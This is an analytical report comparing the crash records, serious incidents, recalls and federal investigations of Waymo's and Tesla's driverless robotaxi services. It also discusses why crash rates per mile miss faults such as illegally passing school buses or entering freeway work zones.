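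The fall in collisions is too large to be chance. At the second quarter's rate, Waymo would have had about 344 in the third. Extra empty driving explains part of the drop, because cars without passengers make fewer stops at the curb. Waymo had 266 collisions in California in the last quarter of 2025, and 42 percent of those at the five worst spots happened during pickups or drop-offs, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Hubbard notes that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 percent, so empty miles can't be the whole explanation.

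### Deaths and serious injuries

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. According to published accounts, another vehicle started each crash.

On January 19, 2025, a speeding car ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in San Francisco. The pileup involved six cars, killed one person and injured five. The sources for this crash are weak. The date comes from *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm, and the details come from a repost on SegmentFault.

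On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the rear of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a right turn, according to Boing Boing (2025). A second car ran over him less than a second later, and its driver fled. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo had its turn signal on and was yielding to a pedestrian.

The third death was in Dallas on August 7, 2026. A car hit a man on Maple Avenue and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

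The Machine Record, a website that compiles incidents involving AI, describes several crashes with serious injuries. Its earliest entry, *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*, concerns a Waymo carrying passengers that had entered an intersection on green. The list below is probably incomplete.

| Date | Place | What happened | Seriously hurt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
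| November 3, 2023 | San Francisco | A fleeing car hit a Waymo and another car, then two pedestrians | A pedestrian | The Machine Record |
| June 2026 | Scottsdale | A speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind | The SUV's driver | The Machine Record |
| July 26, 2026 | Los Angeles | A car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into a Waymo's lane | The pedestrian | The Machine Record |
| July 2026 | Miami Beach | A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle struck a stopped Waymo | The cyclist | The Machine Record |
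| September 2026 | Los Angeles | A speeding SUV crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo head-on | The SUV's driver | The Machine Record |
| October 2026 | Atlanta | A speeding car hit an SUV, then a Waymo that had stopped | Two people in the speeding car | The Machine Record |
| November 16, 2026 | Phoenix | A speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one | The speeding car's driver | The Machine Record |

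The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child's injuries were minor, so the crash would count in Waymo's injury figures but not in its serious-injury figures.

Waymo's total of three serious crashes through June 2026 includes only those in which police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. Waymo marks a crash "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Its rates imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, which would fit the 2023 police chase and the first two deaths. The Scottsdale crash may have been too recent to include. If Waymo later added three more crashes to its total, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

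Later releases may show a smaller reduction. Six of the ten crashes described here happened between July and November 2026, when Waymo drove roughly 110 million miles. At the benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 23 over that distance, so six would be a reduction of about 74 percent. The police may have rated some of these injuries as less serious than Waymo's reports did, but other crashes may be missing from the list.

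Two of the known deaths happened within the 271.3 million miles through June. Human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, according to Insurance Institute data that counts each vehicle involved, so they would have been in about six over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6 percent chance of being in two or fewer. That is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, even before allowing for deaths missing from this count. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

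Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated human drivers behaved, and they cover only one Phoenix suburb.

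## What does Tesla's crash record show?

By November 2026 Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, 24 of them involving cars with no employee inside. Most happened at low speed and injured nobody. The driverless crashes amount to about 12 reports per million miles, compared with 5 to 11 for Waymo under the same federal order. Tesla's true rate could be half as high, because the company does not say which miles it counts.

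### The 43 reports

Motorhead counted Tesla's crash reports from July 2025 through September 2026. Nineteen crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. Two of them injured someone, and one of those injuries required hospital treatment. The first reported driverless crashes were in May 2026. There were three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. One of the September crashes led to hospital treatment.

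Tesla released the narratives of its first 17 crashes in May 2026, after withholding them for months. Thirteen caused only property damage, two had no reported injury and two caused minor injuries, according to *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shrinking fleet.

The table lists 19 crashes with known circumstances. The details come from copies of Tesla's filings on Platform Aeronaut, from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and from The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

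| Date | City | Monitor in the car | What happened | Tesla's speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Yes | An SUV crept into the back of the Tesla at a red light | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| July 2025 | Austin | Yes | A remote operator drove over a curb into a metal fence | 8 mph | Electrek |
| September 2025 | Austin | Yes | A dog ran into the intersection | 27 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
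| September 2025 | Austin | Yes | The Tesla and a reversing car collided in a parking lot | 6 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| September 2025 | Austin | Yes | The Tesla turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain | 6 mph | Electrek |
| October 2025 | Austin | Yes | The Tesla's mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street | 18 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| November 2025 | Austin | Yes | A scooter rider bumped the back of the stopped Tesla | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
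| January 2026 | Austin | Yes | A city bus scraped the stopped Tesla | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| January 2026 | Austin | Yes | The Tesla hit a curb while reversing into a parking space | 2 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| January 2026 | Austin | Yes | A remote operator drove into a construction barricade | 9 mph | Electrek |
| March 2026 | Austin | Yes | A truck hit the back of the Tesla at a stop sign | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
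| March 2026 | Austin | Yes | A car hit the back of the Tesla in a left-turn lane | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| April 2026 | Austin | Yes | A pickup hit the back of the Tesla at a red arrow | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| May 2026 | Houston | None reported | A remote operator hit a tree stump | 2 mph | Electrek |
| May 2026 | Dallas | None reported | The Tesla turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain | 5 mph | Electrek |
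| May 2026 | Austin | None reported | A construction truck reversed into the Tesla on a narrow street | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| June 2026 | Austin | None reported | An SUV reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| June 2026 | Austin | None reported | An SUV changing lanes hit another car, then the stopped Tesla | 0 mph | Platform Aeronaut |
| September 2026 | Dallas | None reported | The Tesla drove over a pothole near roadworks | 29 mph | The Machine Record |

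In nine of the 19 crashes, someone else hit a stationary Tesla. In five, Tesla's software drove into a fixed object or a pothole, and in three a remote operator was driving. The other two involved the dog and the reversing car. Electrek, which often criticizes Tesla, concluded from the narratives that most of the early crashes were other people's fault. In this list the share is closer to half, but the list covers fewer than half of the reports and includes only one from August or September, the busiest months.

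These are Tesla's own accounts, and at least one is inconsistent. Tesla wrote that the Model Y in the June parking lot crash stopped behind the SUV, but a data field in the same filing lists the Model Y's movement as "Backing". Of four reports filed around then, this was the only one in which the Tesla had to be towed.

### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Electrek described three of the five crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

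In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

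In May 2026 a driverless Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While a remote operator was assisting it, the car rolled onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump". It was moving at 2 mph, and only the car was damaged.

The two Austin crashes happened close to the 10 mph limit that Tesla sets for its remote operators. The limit probably helped keep the damage small, but neither it nor the monitors in the cars prevented the collisions.

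Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the data field for the two Austin crashes, so anyone searching only that field would have blamed the software. Tesla first used the remote-operator code in the Houston report.

Electrek also noted that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is because the reports cover only crashes, and Tesla hasn't disclosed how many remote interventions ended without one.

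### The plastic posts, the pothole and the Cybercab

In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla driving through plastic posts around a curb extension. The crash probably did little damage. The video includes a thud and the passenger saying, "It hit em, it hit em," according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. The car continued the trip.

The video doesn't show whether the software or a remote operator was steering. Because the robotaxi struck something, Tesla had to report the crash if it caused any damage, even less than $1,000.

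In the Dallas pothole crash in September, a Model Y carrying two riders was going straight at about 29 mph near roadworks when it drove over a pothole. One rider later told Tesla they had sought medical care, so NHTSA's data lists the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization, though there is no hospital stay in the narrative. A human driver would probably not have called the police about a pothole, but someone may still have been hurt, and a careful driver might have seen the pothole and slowed down.

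This appears to be the only injury in Tesla's driverless crashes through September. Human drivers would have about one injury crash in two million miles too, but one crash is too few to tell good software from bad.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that caused a minor injury that involved a hospital. It isn't clear whether the car was in driverless service. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes, including one in Austin, involved cars with test drivers, steering wheels and brake pedals.

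All four driverless Cybercab crashes happened at 5 mph or less, while one of the four with a test driver happened at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026). Electrek interpreted the difference as a sign that speed is the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving program. However, reporting rules could explain much of the difference. Tesla filed the crashes with test drivers under driver assistance, where it only has to report serious crashes, so a minor low-speed crash with a test driver would not have appeared in the record.

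### What "notable" leaves out

Tesla's Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles, Compton reported on July 22, 2026. That claim can be checked against these reports. Elluswamy also called the safety record "impeccable", according to TechRadar.

Tesla's driverless cars had been in at least six crashes by the end of June, and up to three more by the time of the call. None had a reported injury. If a "notable" crash is one that hurts someone, Elluswamy's statement was accurate.

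He described the incidents as other people hitting Tesla's cars while they were stationary. That fits the crashes involving the construction truck and the two SUVs, but not the one in Dallas, where the car drove into a chain, or the one in Houston, where the car hit a stump while a Tesla employee was controlling it. The Dallas and Houston crashes had both happened two months before the call.

The word "unsupervised" also excludes crashes with a monitor aboard, including the two with injuries. This is reasonable for a claim about driverless cars, but it leaves out at least two-thirds of the crashes up to that point in a service Tesla had been selling to the public for over a year.

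Human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, so most of them would have none either.

### How many crashes per million miles

Tesla's crash rate depends on which crashes and miles the calculation includes. The table shows six versions of the rate, with 95 percent confidence intervals from the Poisson model.

| Crashes counted | Miles used | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
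|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in Austin, July to October 2025 | 0.25 million, Austin only | 32 | 14 to 63 |
| 14 through mid-January 2026 | 0.8 million paid miles | 17.5 | 10 to 29 |
| All 43 through September 2026 | 4.1 million, supervised and unsupervised | 10.5 | 8 to 14 |
| 24 driverless | 2 million unsupervised | 12 | 8 to 18 |
| 21 driverless, without the three under remote control | 2 million unsupervised | 10.5 | 6 to 16 |
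| 24 driverless | 3.8 million, if Tesla left out empty miles | 6 | 4 to 9 |

The eight early crashes are the nine listed in Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, minus one in November. Fortune (2026) used the 14 crashes and 800,000 miles, which is one crash every 57,000 miles. Those miles almost certainly include Tesla's Bay Area service, because the Austin cars had driven only 250,000 miles by October. But all known crash reports from that period are from Austin. Tesla seems to file its Bay Area crashes under driver assistance, if it has to report them at all. Adding the Bay Area's miles without its crashes makes the crash rate look lower than it was.

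The 4.1 million miles have the same problem because the supervised miles also include some driven in the Bay Area. The 24 driverless crashes and the two million unsupervised miles are a better match because both exclude cars with employees aboard.

The last row matters most because Tesla must report crashes on trips without a passenger but doesn't say whether its unsupervised miles include those trips. If Tesla counted only miles with passengers, and its cars ran empty as often as Waymo's did in California, they drove about 3.8 million miles in total. The crash rate would then be about 6 per million miles instead of 12. A definition of the figure from Tesla would reduce this uncertainty more than several more months of driving.

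Excluding the remote-control crashes makes less difference. They are evidence about the staff's driving rather than the software's, but they belong in the service's record because a rider would be in the car whichever was driving.

Electrek concluded that the early crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis was three times worse than that of human drivers. Fortune put it at four times worse by Tesla's own metrics and eight times by NHTSA's. These ratios are unreliable because Tesla's reports include minor incidents, such as scraping a curb at 2 mph, that human drivers rarely report.

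### Compared with Waymo's reports

Waymo's reports under the same federal order are a fairer comparison, since both companies have to report small bumps. By October 2025, Waymo had filed 1,267 reports over 125 million miles, or about 10 per million miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. The article put Tesla's rate at one crash every 62,500 miles, or 16 per million.

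Many of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025, when companies still had to report even the most trivial contacts. 吴 gave Waymo's total as 2,009 in July 2026. If 吴 and the earlier article counted reports the same way, Waymo added about 740 reports while driving roughly 120 to 145 million miles, or five to six per million miles.

吴 also counted 191 Waymo reports over a shorter period, since mid-April, which gives a higher rate. Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month, so the rate is about 11 reports per million miles if the count covers one month and a little under six if it covers two.

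Tesla's rate of 12 crashes per million miles is therefore about the same as the highest estimate for Waymo and twice the lowest. A fleet with the highest estimated rate, 11, would have 24 or more crashes in two million miles about a third of the time, while a fleet with the lowest, six, would have that many less than once in 500 tries. Tesla's cars probably have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's, but there may be no difference if Tesla's mileage total leaves out empty miles.

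The comparison also doesn't account for where the cars drive. Tesla's quieter zones should produce fewer collisions with other cars than central San Francisco does, but Tesla's record includes several crashes in parking lots, where minor collisions are common for any car.

### Few crashes or a rising number?

Tesla's supporters can point to months with hardly any crashes. 吴 found that from mid-April, Tesla reported one new crash, in which another driver hit a stopped Tesla, while Waymo reported 191. Four days after 吴's article, Electrek described four newly published reports. Alvarez (2026) reported two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, both caused by human drivers, with no passengers aboard and no injuries.

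Tesla's crash record is favorable in some respects, since most of the crashes were at low speed, many were caused by other drivers and few people were hurt. The low monthly counts are much weaker evidence of safety, because Tesla had only 14 driverless cars on the road in mid-June, according to 吴. Such a small fleet would have few crashes even if its software were poor.

Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse, with robotaxi crashes rising faster than miles. Dividing the crashes by an estimate of each month's mileage gives mixed results. The estimate assumes that Tesla's unsupervised miles grew steadily between the totals it announced in July and September.

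| Period (2026) | Driverless crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to July 31 | 9 | 470,000 | 19 | 9 to 36 |
| August | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8 to 34 |
| September | 6 | 1 million | 6 | 2 to 13 |

Tesla's crashes tripled between July and August while mileage roughly doubled, so Motorhead's claim holds for those two months. In September, mileage doubled again but crashes fell by a third. Across the whole period, miles grew faster than crashes.

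Motorhead could still be right if Tesla's July total covered only miles with passengers and its September total included empty miles. In that case, Tesla would have driven only about 570,000 miles with passengers in August and September, and its 15 crashes in those months would work out to 26 per million miles. That is higher than 19, but with so few crashes the difference could easily be due to chance.

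Late reports could also change the trend. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after some reports arrived late, several in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. The October 2025 figure of one crash per 62,500 miles implies four crashes over 250,000 miles, but later data show eight through the end of that month. Fortune reported that Tesla also revised a July 2025 report to show that someone had received hospital treatment. September's low count may therefore rise, though it would need about 12 more crashes to match August's rate.

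The crash rate also doesn't seem to have jumped when the monitors left. It was 17.5 crashes per million miles with monitors through mid-January and 12 without them, although the uncertainty intervals overlap and the miles are not equivalent. A monitor in the passenger seat could not have prevented most of these crashes, such as a pickup hitting the car from behind.

### Why FSD (Supervised) figures cannot stand in

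Tesla has far more data from its customers' cars than from its robotaxis, and it claims that drivers using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than other human drivers, according to Motorhead. Like the customers' mileage, that figure reflects the software and its drivers together:

crashes per mile = serious mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver fails to correct

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99 of every 100. The cars will crash once every million miles with a driver and once every 10,000 miles without one. Tesla would have to publish how often drivers prevent crashes before anyone could estimate a driverless crash rate from its FSD record.

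FSD customers also drive on different roads from Tesla's robotaxis. In October 2026, 58 percent of FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, while the robotaxis mostly use city streets. Separating city miles from highway miles would solve that problem, but the customers' record would still come from cars with a driver. Robotaxis also run a modified version of FSD, so the customers' record may describe different software.

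Tesla's crash data may omit some of the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that the company's automatic reporting system receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor cellular coverage and damaged equipment can affect what it records.

The federal reports on these cars are little help in checking Tesla's claim. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports involving FSD or its older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, about 85 percent of the industry's total. It withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of them, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert tries to find out what happened by matching each report's time, city and car with local news of fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD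 engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that the investigation identified three more deadly crashes in November. Without the narratives, outsiders often can't tell whether a system that was engaged in a fatal crash caused it.

Critics of Tesla's robotaxis can't rely on crash figures for Teslas using driver assistance either. Motorhead found 950 crashes with an airbag deployment in these cars in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, with increases of 186 percent on city streets and 160 percent on highways. But customers were also driving much farther with FSD. Their total rose from 6 billion miles in October 2025 to more than 10 billion by May 2026, according to 吴. Even if the crash rate did rise, the cause could be drivers who had come to trust the software and stopped watching the road, which can't happen in a robotaxi because it has no driver.

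## What problems do crash rates miss?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis at least five times because of how they drove. It reported a collision in connection with only one of those recalls, so the faults barely affect its crash rate. Tesla's robotaxis have fewer known faults, but they have driven far fewer miles.

Waymo owns every car it recalls, so nobody has to take one in for repair. The company changes the software, the maps or the conditions in which the cars may drive, and reports the fault to NHTSA.

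| Filed | Fault | Cars | First remedy | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 | No, more incidents followed |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Apparently, but only as a stopgap |
| June 17, 2026 | Entered freeway work zones | 3,871 | Better information on closures, then new software | No, more incidents followed |
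| November 19, 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Final remedy still in development |
| November 19, 2026 | Did not stay stopped for officers directing traffic | 4,488 | New software, November 6 | Too early to tell |

### Why a low average can hide a serious fault

Crash rates leave out most dangerous mistakes, because most don't cause a crash. By the end of 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 cases of a Waymo illegally passing a school bus, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions. Even if each pass had a 1 percent chance of hitting a child, which would be an appalling risk, there would be about a 78 percent chance that all 25 ended harmlessly (0.99^25 ≈ 0.78).

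Human drivers also make such mistakes, but they make them separately. If 100 drivers approach a badly marked lane closure and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading the cones, about five will drive into the work zone. If 100 robotaxis run the same software, they will probably all read the cones the same way. They might handle 19 closures out of 20 correctly and then all drive into the twentieth. The average error rate is the same, but the road crew at the twentieth closure has far more cars driving into its work zone.

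Waymo's record on freeways looks like this. In the spring of 2026 its cars entered work zones 13 times, on just three dates.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every car within days. That helps only if the correction works.

Crash rates leave out harms that involve no collision. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may delay help for someone in an emergency, and one that freezes at an intersection strands its passenger and holds up the traffic behind it.

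### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its red lights and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped and then drove on.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

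Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee ordered an urgent fix on October 30. The new software reached all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pickup and drop-off times. In an earlier incident, a Waymo had passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted by The Robot Report.

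The five November incidents are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo installed it gradually and some of the cars may not have had it yet. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs a case from the following January that is stronger evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

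The software's mistake from the previous autumn played no visible part in this. The car had stopped correctly and was waiting for an answer when a person gave it the wrong one. Even if Waymo had completely corrected the August release, its cars could still have passed school buses.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo moved. This supports Waymo's argument that human drivers set a low standard here. Unlike human drivers, though, a whole robotaxi fleet can start passing stopped buses in the same month because of one software release.

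On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymos to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing.

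The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The first known case came only eight weeks before the installation was finished, while the period since has been much longer and the fleet has grown. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if each mile had become safer. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car.

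### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and continued. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the danger as a loss of control.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided on a recall.

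These limits kept the cars away from the situations that exposed the software's fault, but did not fix the fault itself. That is a legitimate remedy for a Level 4 system, but riders may lose service during heavy rain. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy. None of Waymo's three later recalls concerns flooding, which is mild evidence that the limits have worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

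On December 20, 2025, a power cut left traffic signals dark across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at intersections, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

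A small overload of remote assistance can leave hundreds of cars waiting for help. If each of the 70 agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could answer one request a minute, they could keep up with 60 requests a minute all day. At 100 a minute, the queue would grow by 30 every minute, and 300 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. The rate of remote assistance on an ordinary day doesn't predict such a backlog, because it forms when many cars need help at the same moment.

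Waymo said it would give the software information about power cuts so that the cars would hesitate less at dark intersections, but only another large power cut can test that properly.

California has since allowed emergency officials to send a company an electronic request that its driverless cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state may limit or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply. The rule should help fire crews when the cars can still move, but it would help less when an intersection is full of cars that have stopped to wait for an answer.

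### Freeway work zones

Waymo has now had three rounds of the same problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two.

In Phoenix, Waymos drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures and improved how they respond.

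On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active work zone. The software had failed to recognize the construction, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Washington Times (2026) reported that passenger Elliot Slade said his car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

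Waymo installed a second, broader fix between June 16 and June 29. The new software was better at recognizing work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in a work zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, but Hubbard dated the return to the end of July, so the first trips may have been limited or without passengers.

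The problem came back within months. Eight incidents occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to the recall documents summarized in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three probably involved the cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, although *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that event to November 5. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

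According to Rivers, a day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, which means slowing all the traffic behind them. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and said it was evaluating its performance (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid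 "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The June software may have made such errors rarer, but Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles, so there is no error rate to compare. The DMV didn't need one, because a single car driving at speed past road workers can kill several people, and two fixes had failed to keep Waymo's cars out of work zones.

### Police officers and firefighters

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision. A car stopped for an officer directing traffic but did not stay stopped when something temporarily blocked the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

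Together with the traffic break and the Waymo that an officer had to move during a grass fire, this suggests a weakness in dealing with emergency crews, who often ask drivers to ignore the normal rules of the road, for example by crossing a red light or waiting at a green one.

Most of Waymo's known faults involve a temporary change to the road, such as a school bus extending its stop arm, water covering a lane, a traffic signal going dark, or a crew setting out cones. Waymo's detailed maps are least useful in these cases because they describe the road as it normally is. The software has to rely on what its sensors detect and how well it interprets that.

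NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The table shows the open federal investigations of the two robotaxi services. Other federal investigations cover privately owned Teslas.

| Company | Subject | Agency | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Whether the school bus fix worked | NHTSA | November 6, 2026 |
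| Waymo | Passing school buses in Austin | NTSB | By March 2026 |
| Waymo | Child struck in Santa Monica | NHTSA and NTSB | 2026 |
| Tesla | Speeding in school zones | NHTSA | October 9, 2026 |
| Tesla | Late crash reports | NHTSA | August 2025 |
| Tesla | Whether the Cybercab meets equipment standards | NHTSA | September 3, 2026 |

### Tesla's known faults

Tesla's cars broke traffic laws on camera within days of the Austin launch in June 2025. In one widely shared clip, a car drove for a stretch on the wrong side of the road. Tesla had about a dozen cars in service, all with monitors aboard, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). NHTSA asked Tesla about the incidents.

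The most recent complaint, a petition NHTSA received on September 23, 2026, alleges that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency opened a review on October 9 covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. It lists four reports and no crashes.

The review is an early step in which NHTSA decides whether to grant a petition to investigate a suspected defect. Anyone can file such a petition. Three videos can show that some cars went too fast, but not how often. Still, if the software misreads school-zone signs or ignores their hours, every car may repeat the error twice each school day. Most of those trips would end without a crash, so the fault could last for months without affecting Tesla's crash rate.

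Tesla's other faults are known mainly from crash reports and riders' videos. They include a car that drove through a row of plastic posts in August 2026 and two cars that hit metal chains while turning into parking lots, in September 2025 and May 2026. The two chain crashes suggest an error that Tesla had not fixed, or had only partly fixed, after eight months. Two crashes are too few to tell which, and Tesla hasn't had to explain them as a recall filing would require.

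### Does a longer list mean a worse driver?

Waymo has more known faults partly because it drives much more. School buses in Austin give a rough idea of the effect, because both companies operated there in autumn 2025.

Waymo drove about 20.5 million miles in Austin between January 2025 and June 2026, or about 1.1 million a month. The school district recorded 19 violations by its cars in roughly the first three months of the school year, or about one for every 200,000 miles. Tesla's cars had driven 250,000 miles in the city by October, perhaps 150,000 of them while schools were open. If Tesla's software had been as prone to violations as Waymo's, its cars would have been expected to commit fewer than one, with a nearly even chance of committing none. A clean record for Tesla that autumn would therefore be weak evidence about its software, especially since an employee in each car could have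 intervened.

Rarer events take even more driving to observe. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220 million miles, and the flood that led to its recall came three weeks later. If a fleet meets such a flood once every 220 million miles, a fleet that has driven two million miles has had about a 1 percent chance of meeting one. The true chance depends on the weather, and Tesla's cities in Texas and Florida get plenty of heavy rain.

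Waymo also operates under closer scrutiny than Tesla. California can restrict Waymo's permit, and Waymo's recall filings give the dates and causes of its mistakes. Tesla's driverless cars run only in states that publish less than California does. In Austin, cameras on buses record any company's passing cars.

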